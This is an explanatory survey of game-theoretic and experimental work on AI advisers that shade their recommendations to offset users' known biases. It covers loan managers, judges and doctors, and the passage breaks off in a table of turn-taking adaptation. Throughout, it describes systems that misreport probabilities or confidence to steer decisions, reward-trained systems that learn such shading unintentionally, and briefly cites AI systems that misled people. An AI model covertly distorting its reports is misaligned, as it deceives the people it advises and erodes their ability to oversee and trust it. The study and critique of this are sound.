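# Strategic equilibria when an AI adviser adapts its recommendations to a user's known biases

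## The adviser, the user and three kinds of bias

An AI adviser is a computer system that estimates something a person needs to know and reports the estimate to her. She makes the decision herself, and may follow, adjust or ignore the advice. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, courts to rate the risk that a defendant will offend again, and doctors to get a second opinion on a diagnosis. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites a field experiment in which merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by almost 6%.

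Users can make bad decisions even with good advice, so an adviser that knows how its user errs may try to compensate by changing what it reports. If a loan manager is always too cautious, the system can show her slightly optimistic estimates, and her caution will offset the optimism. This works as long as she keeps interpreting the estimates in the same way. If she learns or suspects that the system is adjusting them, she will interpret them differently, which gives the system a reason to adjust them again. Economists have studied this kind of advice since the early 1980s using game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the other does.

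### Reports, decisions and payoffs

The state is the fact on which the right decision depends. In the loan manager's case, it is the probability $m$ that an applicant will repay. The adviser knows the state or estimates it from data. The raw output is that estimate before the adviser adjusts it for the user. The adviser sends a report $n$, the user makes a decision $y$, and both receive payoffs that depend on the decision and the state. "Adviser" here covers both the system and the firm that designs it, since the system's payoff is whatever the firm trained it to raise.

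*Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) puts all three quantities on a scale from 0 to 1. In its main example, the adviser's payoff is $-(y-m)^2$, which falls as the decision moves further from the state. The report $n$ does not appear in this formula, so the adviser gains nothing from honesty or lying for its own sake. Shading means reporting something other than the raw output to offset, or to use, the response the adviser expects from the user.

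The user has to work out what a report implies about the state. The standard for doing this correctly is Bayes' rule, which combines how common each state is with how often this report would appear in each. Suppose that of 100 applicants, 80 will repay and 20 will default. The system flags 15 of the 20 defaulters and, by mistake, 8 of the 80 repayers. A manager who sees a flag is dealing with one of 23 flagged applicants, of whom 15 will default, so the probability of default rises from 20% to 65%. If she sees no flag, it falls to 5 in 77, or 6.5%.

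The probability of default that a flag implies depends on the adviser's reporting rule. Say the bank thinks its manager lends too freely, and sets the system to flag 32 of the repayers along with the 15 defaulters. A flagged applicant now has a 32% chance of defaulting (15 in 47), and an unflagged one about 9%. A manager who still reads every flag as a 65% chance is a face-value user, meaning that she doesn't change how she responds when the adviser starts to shade its reports. A sophisticated user knows the new rule and recalculates. This correction, called discounting, gives her the right probability for each flag, but it cannot restore the flags' informativeness, which has dropped because they now separate good applicants from bad ones less sharply.

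An equilibrium is a reporting rule for the system and a response rule for the manager such that neither side gains by changing only its own rule. There are several equilibria even when the two want exactly the same thing. In one, the system flags the likely defaulters and the manager refuses them. In another, which works equally well, the system flags the good applicants and the manager lends only to them. The meaning of a flag therefore depends on the reporting rule. There is also a useless equilibrium in which the system flags everybody and the manager ignores the flags. Neither side gains by changing, because the manager learns nothing from a flag that every applicant gets, and the system cannot influence a manager who ignores its flags.

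All of this is cheap talk, meaning that sending a report does not itself reduce the adviser's payoff, nobody can verify the report, and the adviser cannot make binding promises. The founding model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), in which the two sides prefer different decisions. In equilibrium, the adviser reveals only which of several intervals contains the state. Under some further assumptions, the user does better the closer the two sides' preferences are.

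With commitment, the adviser binds itself to a reporting rule before it learns the state, and the user knows the rule. Suppose half of all applicants will repay, the manager lends only if repayment is at least two-thirds likely, and the adviser earns a fee on every loan. Under cheap talk, the adviser would call everyone "good", the manager would expect that, and she would lend to nobody. If the adviser instead commits to calling all the good applicants and exactly half of the bad ones "good", 50 of every 75 applicants with that label will repay. That just meets her threshold, so she lends to all 75, and the adviser earns fees it would not earn under cheap talk.

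A deployed AI model can look committed because its parameters stay the same from one applicant to the next. Whether it is committed in the sense that matters here depends on whether the user can find out its rule and whether the firm could retrain the model without her noticing.

### Different aims, misreading and inertia

Xu and Dean describe two loan managers whom a bank might want to correct. One is unjustifiably lenient towards applicants of their own racial group. The other gives too much weight to small probabilities of default and so rejects applicants who are almost certain to repay. A slanted report could push either manager towards the decision the bank prefers. People commonly call both managers biased, but the two differ in what they would do if they knew everything the adviser knows.

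The lenient manager's aims differ from the adviser's, so she would choose a different decision even if she were fully informed. In the simplest formula, her payoff is $-(y-m-b)^2$, where $b$ measures how far her ideal lies from the adviser's and does not shrink however much accurate information she receives.

The manager who inflates small risks is misreading. Her payoff is the same as the adviser's, $-(y-m)^2$, but she takes a report of $n$ to mean some distorted value $w(n)$. Psychologists have documented many such distortions. In the earlier example, people who neglect base rates would conclude that a flagged applicant has a 75% chance of defaulting because the system catches 15 defaulters out of 20. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) reports experimental evidence that this error interacts with the AI's own errors when its training data contained far more cases of one class than of another.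 Other users underreact. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) includes a simulated person who uses advice only when its confidence exceeds her own by a margin of 0.1. Mistaken beliefs about the world also count as misreading, since someone who wrongly thinks that a group seldom repays has the right goal but fails to achieve it.

Inertia arises when acting on the report, or just paying attention to it, burdens the user but not the adviser. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet collect examples from field studies. Warehouse workers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba took larger boxes than the algorithm recommended, perhaps to make packing easier, and doctors grouped similar tasks together to avoid the strain of switching.

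A user's inertia can give an adviser a reason to exaggerate. For example, a manager has a standing figure of 0.60. Her loss is the square of her error, plus 0.01 for the effort if she changes the figure, so she will move only if the report differs from 0.60 by more than 0.1. The raw output is 0.68. If the adviser reports it honestly, she stays at 0.60. If the adviser reports 0.71, she moves, and her error falls from 0.08 to 0.03. The adviser is better off, but the manager is worse off because the gain in accuracy reduces her loss by only 0.0055, while the effort adds 0.01.

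Inertia could count as a case of different aims, since the user's full payoff differs from the adviser's. I keep the two separate because once a user with inertia has decided to move, she wants to move to the place the adviser prefers.

The distinction between these biases matters most when the user discovers that the adviser is shading its recommendations. A misreader who learns that the system corrects for her error has a reason to accept the correction if she trusts its size, because it gets her what she wanted. A user whose aims differ from the adviser's has strong reason to undo it.

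### Cases that are hard to classify

Xu and Dean give the example of a judge who decides whether to release defendants before trial and treats women more leniently than men with the same reported risk. She may prefer to release women, or she may believe that women are more likely to return for trial, and Xu and Dean point to evidence that they were. They don't say which explains her leniency, and they don't need to if her responses never change. Later in the paper, they let the judge respond strategically and have to choose an explanation. They assume that she "no longer misinterprets probability" and consciously wants a different outcome. Their results about the fixed judge and the strategic judge therefore concern different kinds of people.

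The judge's decisions alone cannot show whether unequal treatment comes from preferences or beliefs. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, prove that a continuum of combinations of preference and belief produces the same degree of unequal treatment. In their hiring experiment, participants acting as employers saw profiles of 20 people who had answered a set of questions, and stated the highest wage they would pay each one. They offered Americans less than Indians, although the Americans had done at least as well. A researcher who assumed accurate beliefs would have concluded that employers disliked Americans. But when asked, employers said they expected Americans to do much worse, and this mistake explained most of the gap. After seeing the true averages, employers changed their offers to 10 further workers in the direction that corrected the error.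 Of the 105 economics papers on discrimination that Bohren and colleagues reviewed, only seven tested for mistaken beliefs.

The adviser can therefore test whether a bias reflects a mistaken belief or a preference by giving the user accurate information and seeing whether her decisions change. The test works only if she believes the information. If she already suspects the adviser of slanting its advice, her decisions may stay the same only because she distrusts it, and the adviser would then mistake her disbelief for a preference.

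Something close to this test took place in Virginia, where courts introduced risk scores into the sentencing of nonviolent offenders. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to the scores but remained lenient with young defendants, whose scores were high. Full compliance with the recommendations would have raised young defendants' probability of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but the actual rise was 4 points. Courts have long shown mercy to young defendants because they regard them as less culpable, so judges who appear to predict poorly may instead have a different aim. Stevenson and Doleac infer that earlier research may have overestimated how often judges mispredict. Their 2024 version says more cautiously that the deviations are "suggestive of alternative objectives". That seems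 about right, since a judge who doubted the scores for young people would have behaved in much the same way.

A user who moves only part of the way towards a recommendation may not be making a mistake. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a user with no other source of advice updates by Bayes' rule to $(\mu_0 + r S)/(1+r)$, where $\mu_0$ is her prior estimate, $S$ the recommendation and $r$ the weight she gives it. If her prior is 0.5 and $r$ is 2, a recommendation of 0.8 moves her to 0.7, and the adviser must recommend 0.95 to bring her to 0.8. A partial move is correct when the recommendation is noisy, so she underreacts only if it is more reliable than she thinks.

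A recommendation can also make the user reluctant to go against it. A judge may hesitate to release a defendant whom the algorithm recommends jailing because she fears a backlash if something goes wrong, even when she has private information suggesting the risk is low. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models this fear as an extra penalty for errors made against the recommendation. The effect resembles inertia, except that the penalty arises only once the adviser makes a recommendation. The recommendation is also no longer cheap talk, because it directly affects the user's payoff. Under regularity assumptions, the model implies that when the penalty for defying one recommendation rises, the adviser should give that recommendation less often.

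Xu and Dean show that, under fairly general conditions, an adviser can learn how a user responds from past reports and decisions, even if all those reports were truthful. It is harder to learn why she responds that way. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who chooses repeatedly among options with unknown success rates, watched by an AI system that sees her choices but never the outcomes. Suppose she registers 90% of successes correctly and mistakes 30% of failures for successes. An option that succeeds half the time will look to her like one that succeeds 60% of the time. She will choose exactly as an accurate user would if the rate really were 60%, so the AI system cannot distinguish the two cases however long it watches.

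Biechy and colleagues then let the system force a run of failures on one option. An accurate user gives that option up, but a user with confirmation bias, who dismisses bad news about what she already favours, stays with it and so reveals her bias. The test can fail for a distortion that does not depend on her beliefs, and it requires the system to tamper with what she experiences. An adviser that sees outcomes, such as a bank that eventually sees repayments, is in a better position than the one in this model.

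### Shading that nobody intended

An adviser can shade well without identifying the kind of bias, because it needs only the pattern of the user's responses. For the same reason, shading can appear in a system whose designers never thought of it. *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation* (Swaminathan and Danks, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who works with a diagnostic AI. The general goal is an accurate diagnosis, but the doctor also wants the chance to perform novel and interesting surgeries, so she tends to judge patients sicker than they are. The system learns by reinforcement, trying different outputs and coming to favour those that earn reward. Its reward depends on whether it and the doctor together reach the right diagnosis. Over many patients, it learns to report these patients as less sick than they are.

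Suppose severity runs from 0 to 100, patients need surgery at 60 or above, and the doctor adds 15 to whatever severity she reads. If the system honestly reports a patient's severity as 50, the doctor judges it to be 65 and wrongly diagnoses a need for surgery, so the system gets no reward. If it reports 35 instead, she arrives at 50, the diagnosis is right, and the system is rewarded. After enough such patients, the system will subtract 15 from the true severity, even if nobody at the company knows about the doctor's bias towards surgery or has written code to account for it.

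Swaminathan and Danks put the argument in general form. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy, meaning the rule from situations to reports, that earns the most reward with a partner who behaves optimally for the general goal. The actual partner behaves differently. If some other report earns more with her than the one $\pi^*$ prescribes, then the best policy with her, $\sigma^*$, must differ from $\pi^*$. A partner's error alone does not guarantee that such a report exists. For a patient with a severity of 30, the doctor's extra 15 points change nothing, so no report improves on the honest one. Nor does any report help with a doctor who chooses surgery regardless of what she reads. In the example, the system learns to shade its reports only from patients with a severity between 45 and 60.

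Grand-Clément and Pauphilet reach a similar conclusion with a different model of the user. Their user follows each recommendation with some probability and otherwise falls back on her old practice, for unspecified reasons. In one example, the algorithm's best plan begins with a newly introduced treatment. The plan is worth 0.55 if the doctor carries it out in full, compared with 0.50 for her old practice. But her old practice never involved the new treatment, and her habitual next step after it is bad. If she follows each recommendation half the time, she will often start the new treatment and then mishandle it, and the expected value drops to 0.275. The best advice for this doctor is therefore to continue her old practice.

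Swaminathan and Danks title their argument "Inevitability of Compensatory Strategies", which is a stronger claim than they prove. A system gains from shading its recommendations only if its reward depends on the final decision. Designers have usually trained decision aids to predict accurately, as Xu and Dean noted in 2023, and a system rewarded for the accuracy of its own output gains nothing by shading it. Some of the supporting evidence is also irrelevant. Swaminathan and Danks cite an AI system that hovered its hand in front of a ball so that a human reviewer would think it had grasped the ball, and CICERO, an AI system that lied to its allies in the board game Diplomacy. Both systems gained by misleading people rather than by making up for a partner's mistake.

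Two more recent papers describe other ways a model's outputs can become skewed without a plan. *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* (2026) found that language models produced systematically different intermediate data when the prompt revealed what the researchers would use the data for, even without a reward for a joint result. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) notes that users may approve of answers that support their biases, and that those ratings may end up in the training data. A system rewarded for the user's approval learns to shift its advice toward her bias, whereas in the doctor's case a system rewarded for correct final decisions learns to shift its advice against that bias.

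The proof about the doctor holds her behaviour fixed. Swaminathan and Danks assume in a footnote that cases arrive independently, so the system's report on one patient does not affect how the doctor treats the next. But a real doctor remembers earlier patients and may notice that they keep turning out sicker than the reports suggested. Swaminathan and Danks expect trouble if she pushes back or finds out what the system is doing. Cowgill and Stevenson (2020), in *Algorithmic Social Engineering*, apply strategic communication models to the problem and argue that predictions distorted to serve a policy lose their informational content, so decision-makers may come to ignore them.

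In the numerical example, a report of 35 stands for a severity of 50. If the doctor works this out and still favors surgery, she will read 35 as 50 and add 15 again, and the system, which is still learning, will report an even lower number. Models of strategic advice are meant to show what a report of 35 means, if anything, after both sides have adapted.

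## Shading advice for a user who takes it at face value

In the simplest case to analyse, the user takes the adviser's reports at face value, so only the adviser adapts. Xu and Dean write the user's response as a fixed function $g$, so that a report of $n$ leads to the decision $g(n)$. Given $g$, the adviser can look for the report $n$ at which $g(n)$ equals the right decision, and send that report instead of its raw output.

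### Working backwards from the decision

For a concrete $g$, Xu and Dean borrow a formula from psychologists who study how people distort probabilities:

$$g(n)=\frac{\delta n^{\gamma}}{\delta n^{\gamma}+(1-n)^{\gamma}}$$

The formula is easier to follow in odds. The odds of a probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, so a repayment probability of 0.8 means odds of 4, or four repayments for every default. The user takes the odds in the report, raises them to the power $\gamma$ and multiplies by $\delta$. If $\gamma$ is below 1, she reacts too weakly to differences between reports. A higher $\delta$ makes all her decisions more favourable, and $\delta$ can depend on anything she notices about the person in front of her. Psychologists call the formula "linear in log odds" because it is a straight line when the report and the decision are both written as log odds.

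Take a loan manager with $\gamma=0.5$ and $\delta=1$, and an applicant whose true probability of repaying is 0.8. If the system reports 0.8, the manager in effect takes the square root of 4 and acts on odds of 2, which is a probability of 0.67. To get her to act on 0.8, the system has to report odds of 16, or a probability of 0.94. For any right decision $m$, the report that produces it satisfies

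$$\frac{n}{1-n}=\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\cdot\frac{m}{1-m}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

The same method can offset a bias between groups. Xu and Dean describe a judge who is more lenient towards women. A male and a female defendant should both receive a decision of 0.4, where higher numbers are more favourable. The algorithm reports 0.27 for the woman and 0.64 for the man, so the judge arrives at 0.4 for both. Someone who audited only the reports would conclude that the algorithm discriminated against women.

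Xu and Dean say that the algorithm has full control of the judge in a given case if some report leads to the right decision. This is possible exactly when the right decision lies in the range of $g$, the set of decisions that the judge would make in response to some report. The formula above always meets this condition because it gives 0 for a report of 0, gives 1 for a report of 1, and rises continuously in between, so exactly one report produces each decision from 0 to 1.

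Other users are harder to steer. The user in the previous section, who starts from an estimate of 0.5 and gives the recommendation twice the weight of her own view, ends up at 0.83 even if the adviser recommends 1. If the right decision is 0.9, the adviser would have to recommend 1.1, which is not a probability. In the extreme case, a user ignores advice altogether and keeps her initial estimate. Stubbornness does no harm, however, when the user already favors the right decision. Xu and Dean give the example of a judge who will consider only harsh sentences for murder, in a world where a harsh sentence is always right.

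Even if the adviser has full control in theory, the display can limit it. Suppose the bank's system shows whole percentages. For the manager with $\gamma=0.5$, the formula turns every true probability above about 0.934 into a report that rounds to 100%. She would then treat an applicant with a 6% chance of default as though there were no risk. This problem is worse for users who react more weakly, because the adviser must give them more extreme reports to compensate.

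### Learning how the user responds

The adviser needs $g$, which it can sometimes infer from a period of honest reports. Suppose that in such a period the manager acted on 0.5 when the adviser reported 0.5, and on 0.67 when it reported 0.8, for two applicants who looked the same to her. In log odds, the reports were 0 and 1.39 and the decisions were 0 and 0.69. The line through these two points has a slope of 0.5 and passes through zero, so $\gamma=0.5$ and $\delta=1$.

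Xu and Dean prove a condition for this formula that is based on the same idea. The data must include two people who share every feature the user considers but for whom the algorithm made different reports. Those features must also vary enough to separate their effects. The adviser does not need to experiment on anyone, because it usually has more information than the user. If a lending officer notices only an applicant's gender while the algorithm also uses credit history, the records will contain many applicants of the same gender with different scores.

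The proof assumes that the adviser knows the right decision without error, that the user's response has no random noise, and that she has no information the adviser lacks. Xu and Dean describe the results as a "fundamental limit", the best that any adviser could do. The assumption about private information is the most likely to cause problems. Suppose that when the adviser reports 0.8, a manager lowers it to 0.6 for applicants who were evasive in the interview and accepts it for the rest. If the two groups are equally common, an adviser that does not see the interviews will find that she lowers 0.8 to 0.7 on average, conclude that she is too timid, and start to exaggerate for all of them. Her estimates will then be too high for the applicants she had been judging correctly, and the exaggeration will cancel part of the adjustment she makes for the evasive ones.

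### Exaggerated confidence in the laboratory

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, by Kailas Vodrahalli, Tobias Gerstenberg and James Zou, describes an early test of this approach on people. Participants did one of four tasks: matching a painting to one of two art periods, telling which of two American cities a photograph showed, detecting sarcasm in Reddit posts, or guessing a person's income level from census data. Each task had 32 questions with two possible answers. Participants answered on a sliding scale, moving further from the middle the more certain they felt. They then saw the advice as a marker on the same scale and could change their response. Confidence earned them more money when they were right and lost them money when they were wrong.

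The "AI" advice was the average response of earlier participants. Vodrahalli and colleagues used these averages because their question sets were fairly small and meant mainly for people, not for training an AI. The averages were roughly calibrated, meaning that their confidence levels were close to how often they were right. In the first round of data collection, with 49 to 79 people per task, participants made limited use of the advice. On the paintings, they were right 63.7% of the time alone and 75.5% after seeing the advice, although the advice itself was right 90.1% of the time. They were also less accurate than the advice in the other three tasks, and in roughly half of all cases they did not change their response.

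Because of that last observation, the model of the user has two stages. One small neural network predicts whether a person will move at all, given her first response, the advice and some demographic facts. A second network predicts how far she will move if she does. For people outside its training data, the second network explained 73% of the variation in how far they moved.

Vodrahalli and colleagues then searched for the change in displayed confidence that would lead this simulated user to the best final answers. If $A$ is the log odds of the raw output, the displayed log odds have size $\alpha|A|+\beta$ and the same sign as $A$, so the recommended answer never changes. $\alpha$ stretches differences in confidence, and $\beta$ sets a minimum. With $\beta=1$, for example, the display never shows less than 73% confidence, even if the raw output is close to a coin toss. With $\beta=0$ and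 $\alpha=2$, this is the same correction that Xu and Dean's algorithm makes for the manager with $\gamma=0.5$. The best $\beta$ they found was large, which suggests that participants more often failed to move at all than moved too little.

Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited 50 new American participants per task and randomly gave each person either the original or the exaggerated advice. Accuracy and confidence in the correct answer were higher with the exaggerated advice in nearly all the tasks, and people changed their responses 3.3% more often on average. The researchers also applied the same transformation, without refitting it, to 50 people per task in the United Kingdom, where final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities. With the two countries combined, the gain in accuracy was statistically significant ($p=0.009$), and the evidence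 for a gain in confidence was much stronger.

These gains depend on the adviser being more accurate than the people it advises. When participants underuse advice that is right 90% of the time, almost anything that makes them follow it more will help. The tasks with the most accurate advice showed the largest gains. In simulations, the exaggerated display raised final accuracy by 3.1 points when the advice was right 85% of the time, but only 0.7 points when it was right 75% of the time. Participants also received no feedback on individual answers, so they had little chance to learn that the advice was less reliable than it looked.

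Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that in their experiments "the AI can mislead the user", and they write that the method is not currently suitable for practical use. They also list as a limitation that they treated each person as static, although people may adapt to the AI over time.

### Changing the recommendation or the form of help

Some advisers recommend actions instead of reporting probabilities. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, the doctor sometimes falls back on old habits, so her actual policy is $\theta\pi_{\text{alg}}+(1-\theta)\pi_{\text{base}}$, a mixture of the recommended policy and her old one. The adherence level $\theta$ is the probability that she follows the advice. If there is only one decision to make, the adviser should recommend the best action whatever the value of $\theta$. Adherence can change the best recommendation when decisions come in sequence, as they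 did for the doctor with the new treatment.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that an adviser that ignores $\theta$ can do arbitrarily worse than both the algorithm and the old practice would do alone. An adviser that takes $\theta$ into account cannot do worse than the old practice, because it can always recommend that practice. The best recommendation changes only at certain thresholds of $\theta$, so a slightly wrong estimate of adherence will often do no damage. This is an advantage over the correction for the loan manager, where any error in $\gamma$ carries over into the report.

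Field evidence supports this kind of adjustment. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a study at Alibaba in which Sun and colleagues predicted which box-size recommendations workers were more likely than not to overrule, and changed those recommendations in advance. Workers departed from the recommendations 19.3% less often, and packing time fell by 4.5%.

An adviser can also leave its recommendations alone and change how it presents them. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built a system that chooses among four kinds of support for each question. It can give a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, help only if the person asks for it, or nothing. It chooses based partly on what the person has got right so far and partly on how much she enjoys effortful thinking,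 a personality trait called "need for cognition". The system learned its policy from records of 142 people who had received the four kinds of support more or less at random while choosing exercise plans for fictional clients.

Buçinca and colleagues tested the result in two experiments, with 316 and 964 participants. People supported by the policy trained for accuracy made better decisions than people who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. In the first experiment, those with a high need for cognition were right 75% of the time with this support, compared with 59% for people alone and 71.4% for the AI alone. A second policy, designed to teach people the task, did so better than the accuracy policy only among people with a low need for cognition, and only in the first experiment.

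A major limitation of the accuracy result is that the policy's inputs included whether the AI's recommendation was correct on each question. The policy often withheld help when the recommendation was wrong. Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) describes this input as the AI model's confidence, but a real system's confidence is only a rough guide to whether it is right. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that using actual correctness is an unrealistic simplification. The experiments therefore show what well-timed support could achieve if the adviser could always detect its own mistakes, which is probably more than a deployed system would achieve.

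Their system also needed earlier data from other people. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* presents Modiste, a tool that doesn't need such data. Modiste starts with no information about a new user and learns, as she works, which form of support suits her.

### Shading for the wrong user

All these methods can backfire if the adviser is mistaken about the user. Suppose the bank replaces its timid loan manager with one who reads probabilities correctly. The system still reports 0.94 for an applicant whose true probability of repaying is 0.8, and the new manager acts on 0.94. Her error is 0.14, slightly larger than the 0.13 error the timid manager would have made with an honest report.

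If the adviser doesn't know which manager it is dealing with, it can hedge by giving a report between the ones that suit each type. A report of 0.87 leads the timid manager to act on 0.72, which is off by 0.08, and the accurate one to act on 0.87, which is off by 0.07. If the two types are equally likely, the average squared error is 0.0056, compared with 0.0089 for an honest report and 0.0100 for a report of 0.94. Hedging reduces the loss but cannot remove it, because no single report is right for both managers.

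The adviser's own estimates can also be biased. Suppose the system is overconfident and computes 0.95 for an applicant whose true probability is 0.8. If it reports 0.95 honestly, the timid manager will act on 0.81, so her supposed bias almost exactly cancels the system's. If the bank "corrects" her, she will act on 0.95. An adviser that compares her decisions with its own estimates cannot distinguish timidity from justified doubt, so it should compare them with actual loan outcomes. This is also difficult, because a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

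### Users who may also consult a personal AI

An adviser may also be unsure whether the user will put the same question to ChatGPT or Claude. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, by Yueyang Liu and Wichinpong Park Sinchaisri, extends the model of the user who mixes a recommendation with her own prior estimate. With probability $p$, she also consults a personal AI and adds its answer to the mix. The adviser can predict the personal AI's answer, since anyone can query the same tool, but must give its own recommendation before knowing whether she will consult it. She still takes every recommendation at face value, as an honest but noisy estimate.

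Let $m$ be the decision the adviser wants, $\mu_0$ the user's prior estimate, and $P$ the personal AI's recommendation. She gives weight 1 to her prior, $r$ to the adviser and $r_P$ to the personal AI if she consults it. The ratio $t=r_P/(1+r)$ then measures how much she trusts the personal AI relative to everything else. The adviser's best recommendation is

$$S^*=m+\frac{m-\mu_0}{r}+\left(1+\frac{1}{r}\right)\frac{pt}{(1-p)(1+t)^2+p}\,(m-P)$$

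The second term corrects for her prior. The third shifts the advice in the opposite direction from the personal AI's error, so if that AI's answer is too low, the adviser aims higher than it otherwise would.

As an example, a shop manager expects to sell 500 units, while the adviser knows that the right forecast is 800. She gives the adviser twice the weight of her own estimate, so $r=2$. The personal AI would tell her 600, and she would give it a weight of 1.5, which makes $t=0.5$. The adviser's best recommendation then depends on how likely she is to consult the personal AI:

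| Chance that she consults it | Best recommendation | Her forecast if she doesn't | Her forecast if she does | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 950 | 800 | – | 0 |
| 10% | 957 | 805 | 736 | 21 |
| 60% | 1,010 | 840 | 760 | 40 |
| 90% | 1,070 | 880 | 787 | 28 |
| 100% | 1,100 | – | 800 | 0 |

The typical error here is the square root of the average squared error. It is zero at both ends of the table, because the adviser knows what she will do and can fully compensate. In between, the adviser has to pick one recommendation for two situations that need different ones, as it did with the two loan managers. Liu and Sinchaisri prove that the loss always has a single peak, at $p=1-1/(t+2)$, which is 60% when $t=0.5$.

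As the user's trust in the personal AI, $t$, grows, the adviser at first counteracts the AI more strongly, because there is more influence to offset. Beyond a certain point the adviser counteracts less, because a strongly shaded recommendation would barely move a user who has consulted the personal AI but would badly mislead one who hasn't. The adviser's loss rises with $t$ throughout, and it is also higher when the adviser can only partly predict the personal AI's answer.

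Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an online forecasting experiment with 69 participants, as part of a university course assignment. Participants played a city manager who had to forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a grant. They made a first forecast, saw advice and then made a final forecast. The advice was a set of numbers fixed in advance and labelled as coming from an enterprise AI, a personal AI or a human expert. When participants saw both AI recommendations, they gave an average weight of 0.37 to the enterprise AI, 0.28 to the personal AI and 0.35 to their own first forecast in their final forecasts.

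In some rounds, participants had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's advice. They obtained it in 50.7% of rounds with a four-character code and 24.6% with a ten-character code. Participants differed widely. Over ten such rounds, 20 of the 69 never obtained the advice and three obtained it every time. In the two rounds with four-character codes, 28 people obtained it in neither round and 29 in both. If everyone had had the same chance of obtaining it, independently in each round, those numbers would have been about 17 and 18. If some people habitually consult a personal AI and others never do, an adviser that learns which people do can give each group its own recommendation and avoid much of the loss in the middle of the table.

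The last part of the experiment tested a crude form of counteraction. If the personal AI's number was 50 too low, the enterprise AI recommended a number 50 too high, so that the average of the two would be right. The average error in final forecasts was 24.9 with this policy and 30.3 with unadjusted advice. The 95% confidence interval for the difference of 5.5 runs from an improvement of 15.4 to a worsening of 4.5, so the policy may have had no effect. Part of the remaining error arose because participants also gave weight to their own first guesses instead of simply averaging the two recommendations.

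Two features of the test make its results hard to apply elsewhere. The experimenters used the true outcome to build the counteracting advice, but a real adviser would have only an estimate. Participants also always saw the personal AI's number when the policy was in use. For someone who hadn't seen it, the enterprise AI's recommendation would have been exactly as wrong as the personal AI's, in the other direction.

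### Users who change without suspecting anything

A user who never suspects shading may still change for other reasons, including the advice itself. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the confidence that an AI displayed. The change could persist after the AI was gone, though it was smaller when people received immediate feedback on whether their decisions were correct.

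This means that the $g$ an adviser works backwards from is not quite fixed. Suppose the timid manager spends a year looking at exaggerated probabilities and becomes bolder, and her $\gamma$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7. A report of 0.94 will now lead her to act on 0.87, although she should still act on 0.8, so the adviser has to keep re-estimating her response. Xu and Dean's condition allows this, since it requires reports to differ between similar applicants but not to be honest.

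The influence can also be useful. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices learned to judge whether images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They practised with feedback, then saw an AI's predictions for 100 cells, and finally worked alone. Everyone saw the same AI, which was right about 94% of the time, but its predictions were displayed in three ways. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too moderate for such an accurate model. A second saw corrected probabilities, which were much more extreme, and a third saw only the predicted category.

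When they worked alone afterwards, only the people who had seen the overcautious display were better calibrated than before. Their calibration error, the average squared gap between the probabilities they gave and how often they were right, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Like most beginners, they had been far too certain at the start, and the display showed them a more suitable level of doubt. They became more cautious in general but did not learn which cells were difficult, and their accuracy improved no more than the other two groups' did.

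This suggests shading in the opposite direction from the experiment with paintings and cities. Exaggerated confidence helped people decide while they could see the advice, but understated confidence helped them judge for themselves later. An adviser that shades its confidence to improve a user's current decision may therefore leave the user worse at deciding alone later, and a bank or hospital would have to choose which it wanted to improve. A third option is to align the AI's confidence with the user's own. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment makes the best way of deciding with the AI's help more efficient to learn.

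The cell experiment did not test secret shading. The AI's cautious probabilities were a by-product of training it on human judgments, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* ends with a warning that its results do not justify covertly misreporting a model's uncertainty. Participants could have corrected for the caution by reading each probability as more extreme than it looked, because the experimenters had told them that the AI was about 94% accurate, which implies more certainty than it usually expressed. Their later answers suggest that most of them took the probabilities at face value.

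## What happens when the user learns that advice is shaded

A loan manager who works with the same system for years has many chances to notice that its reports are inaccurate. Suppose it shows her 0.67 for applicants whose true probability of repaying is 0.8. Of every 100 such applicants who get a loan, about 80 will repay instead of 67. If 0.67 were accurate, a gap that large would occur less than 1% of the time. Xu and Dean leave open how a user detects shading, but a record of scores and repayments would be enough here.

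The user's response depends on whether she shares the bank's aim. Xu and Dean analyse a user with a different aim, who reads probabilities correctly but wants more favourable decisions than the adviser does for everyone with a particular feature. For example, she may believe that women should get more loans.

### Taking turns

In the first version of the game, the manager and the bank take turns adapting. Each picks the best rule against the other's latest rule and ignores what will happen afterwards. The manager wants to act on the true odds of repayment multiplied by a number $\delta$ greater than 1, while the bank wants her to act on the true odds.

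In this example, $\delta$ is 2 and the applicant's true probability is 0.8, or odds of 4. The figures in the table are calculated here from Xu and Dean's formulas.

| Turn | Who adapts | Report | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 2 | System | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 3 | Manager | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 4 | System | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 5 | Manager | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 6 | System | 0.33 | 0.80 |

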